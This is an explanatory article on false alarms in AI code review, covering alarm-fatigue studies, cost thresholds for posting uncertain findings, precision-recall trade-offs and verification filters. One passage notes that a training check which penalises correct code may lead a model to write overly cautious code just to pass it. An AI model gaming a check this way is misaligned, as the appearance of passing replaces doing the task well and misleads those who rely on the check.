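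They did keep using more sophisticated analysis to remove false positives. Users never have to follow that reasoning, because they only see a shorter list. But they have to retrace every step behind a finding the tool reports, and each extra step is another chance to get lost or stop believing it. The same probably holds for AI reviewers, which can trace a suspicion through a long chain of files. They can use any amount of reasoning to discard a weak finding, but the code's author must be able to follow the argument for each finding they post.

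Christakis and Bird found signs that developers expected little from analysers. They classified 256 incidents in which a fault in a Microsoft online service needed an engineer's immediate attention, and 65% were reliability errors. Yet only 30% of the surveyed developers thought an analyser could have caught the reliability errors they encountered, compared with 69% for breaches of recommended practice. Christakis and Bird suggest that annoying tools may have kept developers from discovering what analysers can do. The developers may also have been right about the tools they had. But an AI reviewer that mostly posts nits could lead developers to expect nits and skim past a warning about double charges.

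Some developers put up with many false alarms. When Microsoft's developers had to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false positives even if the tool missed real problems, and 50.7% wanted more real problems found even if that meant false positives. *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) describes developers in several projects working through piles of false positives in case some were real. It also quotes praise for an extremely expensive tool that seemed to miss obvious bugs at random but was worth having because it caught bugs that people missed. Only 9% of the Microsoft developers said they had used analysers and then stopped, and the main reasons they gave were changes of team or team policy and the lack of a suitable tool. That low figure doesn't show that false alarms did no harm, because developers can keep a tool switched on and stop reading its output.

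### Experiments on false alarms

Psychologists have studied the same problem with alarms in aircraft, cars and control rooms, and call it the *cry-wolf effect*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) explains why so many alarms are false. Designers of safety systems want to miss as few dangers as possible, so they set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity. People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly or not at all.

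*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a habit known as *probability matching*. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

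Matching works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone matches that rate by responding to 25 alarms at random. On average, only about six of those will be true, so the person misses about 19 real problems and wastes about 19 responses. Someone who ignored every alarm would be right 75 times out of 100, compared with about 62 for the matcher. Someone who responded to every alarm would catch all 25 problems. So matching is a poor strategy whether people want to be right as often as possible or can't afford to miss anything.

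An alarm system also influences people while it is silent. Researchers call it *compliance* when people act on an alarm, and *reliance* when they carry on with other work because no alarm has sounded. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed dangers reduce only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. A quarter of them had no alarm. The others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials.

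| Alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Score for detecting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 |

The score measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better. Both faulty alarms were right in 60% of trials. The alarm prone to false warnings caught every failure (100% recall), but only 56% of its warnings were correct (56% precision). The alarm prone to misses caught only 20% of failures, though all its warnings were correct. Students whose alarm gave many false warnings did worse than students with no alarm. Those whose alarm missed most failures didn't do significantly worse than students without one.

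False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Even while the alarm was silent, students who heard many false alarms steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. They didn't need to check it, because their alarm never missed a failure. An earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights and found that false alarms drew their attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

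The students in the false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% in the group with a perfect alarm. Most of their mistakes came from accepting false alarms, which they did 35% of the time. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI reviewer by changing correct code because a comment sounded plausible. The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and the researchers had told them what kind of error to expect.

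False alarms also differ in how much they reduce trust. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) tested various collision warnings on 64 people in a driving simulator. For two of the groups, only 5 of 17 alarms called for the driver to act. The other 12 came at random in one group, and in the other they came when the driver could see a possible cause, such as a car parking ahead. The random alarms reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, but the alarms with a visible cause increased both. This suggests that a mistaken review comment may do less harm if the code's author can see what prompted it. For example, an author who learns that the payment service discards duplicates can still see why a retry after a timeout looked risky.

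Evidence is mixed on whether unreliable alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people ignored warning cues whether or not the cues were highly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

### How far these results apply to code review

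A pilot or nurse may have only seconds to respond to an alarm, often in the middle of another task. A developer usually has hours to read a review comment, which stays on the pull request until someone deals with it. The comment can also include evidence, whereas a tone or light gives little indication of what triggered it. Developers who read each comment and judge it on its merits can therefore do better than probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct. They can also learn to trust an AI reviewer on some kinds of defect and not on others.

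In other respects, developers are worse off than the people in these experiments. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment saw a green or red flash after every trial, which told them whether they had been right. A developer who dismisses a false alarm may learn quickly that it was false, but one who dismisses a correct warning may not find out for months, or ever, so developers could come to underestimate an AI reviewer's precision. Defects are also much rarer in code than failures were in that experiment, where the gauge failed in half of the trials. The rarer the defects, the harder it is for a reviewer to find most of them without raising many false alarms.

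So the exact percentages from these experiments shouldn't be used to set limits for AI reviewers. The general pattern, in which people give less attention to a source that has often been wrong, is more likely to apply, since Google and Coverity saw much the same thing among developers. But developers may lose time to false alarms long before they start ignoring warnings. Most of the developers who told Newman and colleagues how they respond to AI comments were still checking them.

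Developers may also take an AI reviewer's silence to mean that a change is safe. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes relying too much on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes. A reviewer that posts only what it can prove may have excellent precision and still miss most defects, like the alarm that announced 8 of 40 failures. Dixon and colleagues' students knew that their alarm missed failures, so they could watch the gauge themselves. An author who sees no comments on the payment change can't tell whether the AI reviewer found nothing wrong or left out an uncertain concern.

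## When an uncertain comment is worth posting

Before posting an uncertain concern, an AI reviewer has to weigh the code author's time against the risk of missing a defect. Many teams require most comments to be correct. This is hard to achieve because most changed code has no defects, and the requirement doesn't account for how much harm each defect would do.

### Why rare defects lead to so many false alarms

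Suppose an AI reviewer reads 1,000 changed passages of code, 20 of which contain a defect. It flags 80% of the defective passages and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That gives 16 correct findings and 49 false alarms (5% of 980), so about three in four of its comments are wrong (a precision of 16/65, or about 25%), even though it judged 95% of the sound passages correctly.

The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of passages that are defective. Finding more defects hardly helps, because a reviewer that caught all 20 would still have a precision of only 29%. Halving the rate of false alarms helps more, raising precision to 40%. To reach 90% while still catching 16 defects, the reviewer could raise fewer than two false alarms in 980 sound passages.

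Current models have the same problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six of them on whether they could judge short Python and Java programs against written requirements. When the models had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted only 0.8% of the buggy ones. These rates reflect corrections Farrag made to faulty labels in the test data. Farrag calculated that 12.1% of rejections would be wrong if 30% of submitted programs had bugs, and 34.7% if 10% did. At the 2% in the example above, the same error rates would make about three-quarters of the rejections wrong.

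Reviewers of whole pull requests do worse than this. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports a precision of 25% to 38% for its own system, which found 12% to 20% of the known issues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23% to 29% of them with two of the models tested, but its precision was only 7% to 8%. The benchmark counts a comment as correct only if it matches one of 1,505 reference comments, so these figures probably understate precision.

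### The value of a finding

In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described how OpenAI trained its code reviewer. They wanted findings for which the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost, and wrote the value of a finding as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

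The benefit of a comment is the harm it prevents. The code's author spends effort checking the comment whether or not it is right. A wrong comment can also do further damage, for example if the author changes code that was fine.

The expression leads directly to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost saved, *V* the verification cost and *F* the false-alarm cost. The comment is worth posting if

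p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Collecting the terms with *p* gives

p × (S + F) > V + F

and therefore

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Trębacz and colleagues don't put numbers on these costs. Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of damage:

| Cost of the defect if nobody comments | Confidence needed to post |
|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 9% |
| 60 minutes | 38% |
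| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 5 minutes | never worth posting |

The last row is there because avoiding the defect isn't worth the time it takes to check the comment. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but stylistic comments, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

The AI reviewer was 30% confident that the retry could charge a customer twice. If the shop would spend 300 minutes on refunds and repairs after a double charge, posting the comment saves an expected 0.3 × 300 − 10 − 0.7 × 20 = 66 minutes. At the same confidence, a comment is worth posting for any defect that would take more than 80 minutes to deal with, even though the comment is more likely to be wrong than right.

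How much a comment helps depends on what would happen without it. If an automated test would catch the defect ten minutes later, the comment helps very little, however bad the defect would be for customers. A comment about the payment concern would help more, because few test suites simulate a payment service that charges the customer but whose response never arrives.

Verification times vary even more. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described several occasions of thinking a comment was wrong and learning only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes 60 minutes, the threshold for posting a comment about a 300-minute defect rises from 9% to 25%. The expression also omits the risk that an author gives up after ten minutes and dismisses a correct finding.

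Evidence such as a failing test might shorten the check from ten minutes to two, which lowers the threshold for a 15-minute defect from 86% to 63%. For a 300-minute defect, the threshold falls only from 9% to 7%. Evidence therefore makes the most difference for small defects, though authors will also welcome it for serious ones.

Asking for evidence can also cause false alarms. Farrag found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts and supply fixes than when they gave a verdict alone. Per 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, requiring explanations and fixes would add about two false rejections but also produce about nine fixes that pass the program's tests. With the figures used above, the explanations would make up for the extra false rejections if they cut the average check from ten minutes to about six. Nobody has timed developers to see whether explanations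 save that much time.

Finally, an alert can interrupt someone. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) treats the disruption from an alert as dependent on what the person is doing when it arrives. Since this is uncertain, the system weights the disruption in each possible state of attention by its probability. A review comment waits on the pull request and interrupts nobody by itself, but a bot that sends a notification for every comment also causes this disruption.

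### One precision limit for every finding

Google's 10% limit on effective false positives doesn't depend on a defect's severity. An AI reviewer allowed to post only findings that are at least 90% likely to be correct would have to drop the payment comment, which is worth 66 minutes. But it could post a comment that is 95% likely to be right about a defect that would waste 8 minutes, even though posting it would lose the team about 3 minutes on average.

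A single limit does have practical advantages, because a team can check it by counting, whereas the costs in OpenAI's expression are guesses and an AI reviewer's confidence may be badly calibrated. Uber uses an approach in between. According to *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), the company's AI reviewer has separate confidence thresholds for each type of reviewing assistant, programming language and category of comment, based on developers' feedback and on evaluations. Such thresholds can allow for a missing error check usually mattering more than a naming problem, without anyone having to estimate the cost of each defect in minutes.

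*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a reviewer can raise its precision by deleting findings that are likely to be wrong, and that the precision figure doesn't show how many of the deleted findings were real. A team that sets a precision limit should therefore also check a sample of the deleted findings.

However, an AI reviewer that applies OpenAI's expression to each comment separately can post too many wrong comments. If every finding concerned a 300-minute defect and had a 10% chance of being correct, each would be worth 2 minutes, so the reviewer would post them all, even though nine out of ten would be wrong. Developers would stop reading the comments long before the correct ones saved enough time to make up for the time wasted on the wrong ones.

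### When false alarms cost attention

OpenAI's expression leaves out alert fatigue. If a false alarm makes authors less likely to read later comments, its harm includes the value those comments lose.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. An AI reviewer posts ten comments a week, each about a possible defect that would take up 120 minutes, and 80% of them are correct. As before, checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm takes 20. Authors read a share of the comments equal to the reviewer's recent precision, and unread comments neither save time nor use it. This reading pattern resembles that of most students in Bliss and colleagues' experiment, who matched their responses to the share of true alarms.

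Each of the ten comments is worth 82 minutes if the author reads it (0.8 × 120 − 10 − 0.2 × 20). Authors read 80% of them, so the week's comments are worth 656 minutes.

Now the reviewer adds one finding with 30% confidence. The reviewer's expected precision falls from 80% to about 75%, and authors read fewer of the other comments. To make up for that, the new finding has to be worth at least 49 minutes when read. The payment comment is worth 66 minutes, so the reviewer should still post it, but it adds only about 13 minutes to the week's total.

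A comment about a 30% chance of a 150-minute defect does worse. It is worth 21 minutes by OpenAI's expression, so the reviewer should post it. In the model, posting one comment like this lowers the week's total by about 21 minutes, and posting ten lowers it by about 90 minutes.

The confidence needed to post one more comment now depends on how precise the reviewer's other comments are:

| Cost of the defect | No effect on attention | Other comments 50% correct | Other comments 80% correct |
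|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 9% | 17% | 26% |
| 60 minutes | 38% | 43% | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 62% | 82% |

For the two more serious defects, the threshold for posting is highest for the reviewer with the better record, because it has more of developers' attention to lose than a reviewer that is already wrong half the time. This fits Coverity's experience that early mistakes damage a tool's reputation with new users.

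The bottom row shows a flaw in the model. A comment that is more likely to be right than the reviewer's other comments raises the reviewer's precision, which makes developers more likely to read the others. The reviewer could therefore gain attention by posting trivial but correct remarks. Real developers would probably notice and might start to expect only trivia. A better model would make attention depend on how often comments turn out to be worth reading, but someone would have to measure that.

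The size of the attention effect is also uncertain. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders that a medical records system showed to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If comments on a pull request had the same effect and were all equally valuable, posting three would achieve more than posting two or four.

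That calculation isn't a general rule, because the study compared clinicians who differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were, and it measured whether they accepted reminders, not whether they read them. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review of many studies that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In their own data, six newly introduced reminders didn't lose their effect over time. Repetition seemed to matter, since acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. An AI reviewer can easily avoid that problem by not repeating a comment that the author has already answered.

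If further research found that false alarms barely affect developers' attention, the thresholds in the table's first column would be about right. Driving simulator research offers some support for this. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a study in which drivers did better with false alarms than with perfect ones, because they had learned to ignore the system and so suffered less when it missed a danger. This offers little reassurance to anyone designing an AI reviewer, since a developer who ignores its comments gains nothing from the correct ones.

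### Precision first or recall first

Trębacz and colleagues put precision first, arguing that people bypass a noisy or slow safety tool even if it works. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall to gain developers' trust. Roy Choudhary and colleagues reached the same view at Uber, where developers quickly lost confidence in a tool that made poor suggestions.

Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, objects that this reasoning assumes a human reads the findings first. If a program sorts them before any developer sees them, a wide search takes none of developers' time. The company has an interest in the argument, but it is sound when findings are sorted this way. Part of the disagreement is about different stages of the work, because a reviewer can look for defects with high recall and still post only a few of them.

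Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to "be conservative" when reviewing code may investigate just as thoroughly, find the bugs, and then leave out those it considers too minor. Its measured recall then falls even though it has become better at finding bugs. That guide and *Prompting Claude Opus 5* both recommend asking for every finding, including uncertain ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering them in a later step. If the model must filter its own findings, Anthropic suggests describing the threshold concretely, for instance as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test, instead of asking for "important" issues.

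The right balance for what gets posted depends on the use.

The argument for precision is strongest in everyday review, because most defects are easy to fix later, the same developers see comments every day, and nobody is waiting for a complete list. But developers also notice omissions. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, incomplete AI comments were the most common problem, and 54% of respondents encountered them at least half the time. A team that wants precision can still make an exception for a few serious suspicions, such as the double charge. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance through written instructions, and Trębacz points out that different codebases need different levels of scrutiny.

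Recall deserves more weight in security-critical code. If the deleted rights check exposed every customer's records, the damage might take 5,000 minutes of work to repair, and the threshold for posting would fall to 0.6%. But designers of safety alarms also set low thresholds because a missed problem can do so much harm, and most of those alarms are false. A model that exaggerates severity could justify nearly every comment this way, so it should support its estimate with evidence, such as which records the function exports. The low threshold also makes most sense if someone has set aside time to check these findings, because they are then less likely to stop paying attention.

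**Deciding whether a change may merge.** Some teams let an AI reviewer approve changes without a person also reading the code, which makes a missed defect more harmful. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests. The prompt told the models to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the models rejected correct patches 9% of the time and accepted wrong ones 59% of the time. Even the best combination accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

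Those reviewers raised few false alarms, which would help people reading their comments, but their approval was weak evidence that a patch was correct. This result depends on strict tests, though. For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, Shen and colleagues found that the original bug report may not require what the failed test checks.

**Checks used in training.** An AI reviewer can also check the code a model writes during training. Trębacz and colleagues want such a check to catch as many mistakes as possible, even though that makes it oversensitive. No developer has to read and verify its findings, so the threshold falls to F / (S + F). The check can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer the author's intent.

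False alarms still do harm in training. If the check keeps penalising correct code, the model may learn to write overly cautious code to pass. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training check and the deployed reviewer as separate systems, and warn that using one system for both could make both worse.

### CriticGPT's adjustable trade-off

OpenAI had already tried to control this balance with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and described in June 2024. CriticGPT critiqued ChatGPT's code to help the people whose ratings OpenAI used in training. It reviewed short answers and couldn't search a repository, so it was far more limited than the AI reviewers of 2026.

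*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how the critic model was trained. Contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded their changes. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug because they knew where it was. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, and models that caught more real bugs also invented more.

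To adjust the balance, the researchers had the model produce 28 samples for each answer and picked the critique with the highest score:

reward score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The reward score came from another model, trained to predict how highly people would rate a critique. The length modifier was a bonus for each passage the critique highlighted as a problem. In effect, an extra comment was kept if it lowered the reward score by less than the bonus. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also included more invented bugs and nits. The researchers could change the bonus without retraining.

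The best setting was unknown because finding it would have required collecting separate training data at each setting and comparing the resulting models, which was too expensive. OpenAI's later expression shows what such a choice depends on, but someone still has to supply the costs.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critiques could check each claim against the code, and they often deleted some of the comments. Working with the model, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. Changing the length modifier couldn't achieve this, because inventing fewer bugs that way always meant missing more real ones.

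## Checking a suspicion before anyone sees it

An AI reviewer can avoid many false alarms by checking its suspicions before it posts them. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT did this by hand. Some AI reviewers now have a *verification step*, a second pass in which a model tries to confirm or refute each finding. This removes a lot of wrong guesses, but it can also remove correct ones if the model can't access the evidence that would confirm them.

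### From first guess to posted comment

Anthropic sells a review service for GitHub that works this way. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the service's documentation, a review has five steps:

1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.
2. A verification step compares the candidate findings with how the code actually behaves, to filter out false positives.
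3. The service merges findings that describe the same problem.
4. It ranks the remaining findings by severity.
5. It posts them as comments on the lines concerned, with a summary.

In the example of the deleted rights check, an agent looking for security holes might notice that `require_admin(user)` is gone from the function that exports customer records. Another agent, looking for changes in behaviour, reports the same deletion in different words. The verification step then searches the repository for other code that checks the user's rights before the export runs. If the export is an administrative page and all such pages pass through a shared check, the suspicion is wrong and no developer has to read about it. If the export isn't one of those pages, the reviewer has a much stronger case, and it combines the two reports into one comment.

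A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, depending partly on how many candidate findings need checking. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of wrong findings is probably higher, because engineers may ignore some without marking them. The service had findings on only 31% of pull requests with under 50 changed lines, compared with 84% of those with over 1,000.

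The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built a cheaper system for its own developers. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a first attempt in which engineers gave a model the diff and a rough prompt. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and advised developers to "consider adding error handling" to functions that already had it. The company now runs up to seven specialised reviewers, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model merges duplicate findings, corrects miscategorised ones and drops any that look speculative, trivial or false. If it isn't sure about a finding, it checks the source code.

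In the system's first month, reviews cost $1.19 and produced about 1.2 findings on average, and half finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The system saves some money by normally assigning only the coordinator and one general reviewer to changes of ten lines or fewer, unless they touch files that look security-related. The retry change in the payment example removes one line and adds another, so it could get this smaller review even though a mistake in it could cost customers money.

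Neither company's account gives the number of real defects its filtering discards, so the price difference doesn't show what a team gets for the extra money.

### From a cited line to a reproduced crash

How far a check can settle a suspicion depends on the evidence it produces. Suppose a shop's website calculates a product's average rating like this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
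```

The AI reviewer suspects that the page of a product with no ratings will fail, because dividing by zero causes an error in Python.

A cited line is the weakest useful evidence. Citing the division shows that the code exists and does what the comment describes, which rules out comments on imaginary code and guesses based on a function's name. Anthropic suggests that teams require a file and line number for every claim about behaviour. But the line alone doesn't show that the list of ratings can ever be empty.

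A reviewer can check whether a suspected bug could occur by tracing a path from input to failure. For example, it may suspect that `average_rating` fails on an empty list. Someone adds a new product, a customer opens its page, and the page loads an empty list of ratings and passes it to `average_rating`. If the page skipped the calculation for unrated products, the reviewer would find out while tracing this path. It could still misread a step, since it has only read the code and not run it.

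A failing test removes doubt about what the function does. The reviewer calls `average_rating([])` and gets the error. But a test can supply an input that the rest of the program never produces, or expect a result that nobody asked for, so it is much more convincing when combined with a traced path.

The strongest evidence is a crash that the reviewer reproduces in the running program. The reviewer starts the shop, adds a product, opens the page and sees the error. Reproducing a crash this way requires a working copy of the whole system, including its database, which many reviewers don't have. Some defects don't cause a crash. If the function returned the wrong average, a failing test based on the written requirements might be the best available evidence.

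Evidence can also refute a suspicion, and sometimes one line of code is enough. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI comment that advised a developer to call `isPresent()` on a value. That call works on an `Optional`, a Java container that may be empty. But the diff called `.length()` on the same value, and an `Optional` doesn't support `.length()`, so the value had to be ordinary text and the advice was wrong.

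Failing to confirm a suspicion does not refute it. If the reviewer writes a test and it passes, the code may be fine, or the test may have missed the conditions that trigger the defect. Timing-dependent defects are especially hard to trigger, and Cloudflare lists them among the things its reviewers regularly struggle with.

### What repository access and more computation bought at OpenAI

A reviewer that sees only the diff can't trace a code path through other files or run a test. Most early AI reviewers worked this way because it was fast. Trębacz and colleagues compared this approach with letting the model read the whole repository and run code, and had people judge the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the added access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer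 false alarms. A version that OpenAI trained specifically for review made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

Better access improved both precision and recall, whereas raising the threshold for posting usually improves precision but lowers recall. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading other files and how much from running code, because the model got both abilities together.

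OpenAI also tested how extra computation affects an AI reviewer. The researchers collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and humans had confirmed, then ran a newer reviewer on the same code with different limits on how much text it could generate. Even when limited to a small fraction of the text the code-writing model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Extra computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Under tight limits, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

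Trębacz and colleagues explain that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, but showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. Their test can't show whether more computation also finds new defects, because it contained only known problems. Those problems may also have been easy for this kind of reviewer, since a similar one had found them first. The result is therefore good evidence that extra computation helps a reviewer discard wrong suspicions, but weak evidence that it barely improves recall.

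More computation doesn't always reduce false alarms. Anthropic's tool for reviewing code on a developer's own computer reports only its highest-confidence findings at low and medium effort. At higher effort, it reviews the code more broadly and may include less certain findings. A team that raises the effort level to get more reliable comments could instead get a larger number of doubtful ones.

### Why first guesses are often wrong

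Models sometimes find fault with correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirements. In one condition they gave only a verdict, in another they added an explanation, and in a third they also proposed a fix for any program they rejected.

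The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected in one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

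All five models did worse when they had to give an explanation and a fix than when they gave only a verdict, although adding just an explanation helped two of them slightly. These models are now old, and the newer ones that Farrag tested rejected far fewer correct programs, so the percentages in the table are weak evidence about current reviewers.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input for which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model had invented a requirement. It reported nonexistent boundary errors, such as a loop stopping one step early, in 13%, and misread requirements in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

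A verification step can check for most of these errors by prompting the model for the exact requirement that the code breaks, which exposes invented requirements, and for an input that gives the wrong result, which the model can then test. Jin and Chen recommend asking for both. They also suggest prompts that distinguish a possible risk from a confirmed violation, so that a model doesn't have to present every doubt as a defect.

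A model can be right to reject a program but wrong about the cause of the bug. When the models rightly rejected a buggy program, they described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time, but they identified the type of mistake only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. A failing test would confirm that the bug exists, but the comment could still send the developer to the wrong line, so the verification step should check the stated cause as well as the failure.

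Tantithamthavorn and colleagues examined 143 review comments that three models had written on 97 pull requests at the software company Atlassian. Human annotators found that 32 of the comments (22%) made at least one claim that the diff didn't support.

### How well filters separate good comments from bad ones

Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the model's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the same tests. If both pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary. The filter overturns the rejection in that case, and also when the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter keeps the rejection. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts, with the failed tests as a guide.

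The filter cut the average share of correct programs that the five models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% in one set of tasks, from 69.0% to 28.9% in another and from 51.0% to 24.0% in the third. Most models also accepted slightly more of the buggy programs, because the tests missed some bugs. However, the filter used the tests that came with the tasks, which are close to an answer key, and a code reviewer rarely has tests like that. A pull request's existing tests often pass already, and they may not cover the behaviour in question.

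HalluJudge, the filter that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues built for Atlassian, gives a model the diff and the comment and asks whether the diff supports every claim in the comment. It doesn't run any code. The best version had a precision and recall of 0.85 in detecting unsupported comments. At those rates it would catch about 27 of the 32 unsupported comments and wrongly flag about five of the other 111. A simpler version did nearly as well for less than one cent per comment. Averaging the scores of all four versions did worse than the best one alone, so asking the same model about the same diff in several ways is no substitute for new evidence.

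The filter looks much weaker when judged by developers' ratings. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also ran it on 557 comments that Atlassian's developers had marked with a thumbs up or down. Based on the published figures, the version with the best detection score passed about 65% of the comments developers liked and about 63% of those they disliked. Filtering out unsupported comments would therefore hardly have changed the mix of liked and disliked comments that developers saw. They may have disliked many comments for being trivial, which the filter doesn't check, but it would also have removed about a third of the comments they liked.

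In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on developers' reactions instead. Developers at a large internet company could accept, reject or ignore each AI comment. These reactions are unreliable labels, because a developer in a hurry may ignore a correct comment. They trained six models, using rejected comments as bad examples and accepted ones as good examples. For five of the models, they also added ignored comments to the good examples, in different proportions. The more ignored comments a model was trained on, the less likely it was to block a comment.

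Experienced engineers then labelled up to 1,000 comments by hand. Yu and colleagues used these labels to choose the combination of models that blocked the most bad comments for each good one lost. They had this combination relabel the original data, about 75,000 comments. In one version, a comment counted as bad only if all the chosen models agreed, while another required only a majority. They then trained the final filter on the new labels.

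The test set for the filters was 1,000 AI comments on open-source pull requests, half good and half bad. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Filter | Bad comments blocked | Good comments blocked | Good share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with instructions | 71.0% | 46.4% | 65% |
| Trained on the raw reactions | 78.0% | 39.2% | 73% |
| ConceptRM, majority | 56.8% | 18.0% | 65% |
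| ConceptRM, unanimous | 42.4% | 9.6% | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the majority version of ConceptRM filtered comments with equal precision, but Claude kept 268 good comments and ConceptRM kept 410. Measuring only precision would have missed this difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, so newer ones may block fewer good comments.

The relabelling also suggests that a rejection is weak evidence that a comment is bad. The unanimous version reclassified about 70% of the rejected comments as good, but this was the models' judgement rather than the engineers', so some of those comments may have been bad.

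HalluJudge and ConceptRM judge a comment from the diff alone, and neither study tested a verification step that can open other files and run code. Such a step should do better, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's comparison.

### Why the search shouldn't do the filtering

A filter can't recover a suspicion that the search left out. This is the main reason Anthropic advises, as described earlier, asking for every finding and selecting later. Its guide to Claude Opus 4.8 recommends telling the model that a separate step will do the filtering and that its job is coverage. Earlier models followed instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" less faithfully, so those instructions did less harm.

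Suppose a set of changes contains 20 real defects, and the verification step keeps 80% of the real defects it receives and 10% of the wrong findings.

| Instruction to the search | Candidates | Posted after verification | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 15 real, 60 wrong | 12 real, 6 wrong | 67% | 60% |
| Report only serious, certain issues | 10 real, 10 wrong | 8 real, 1 wrong | 89% | 40% |

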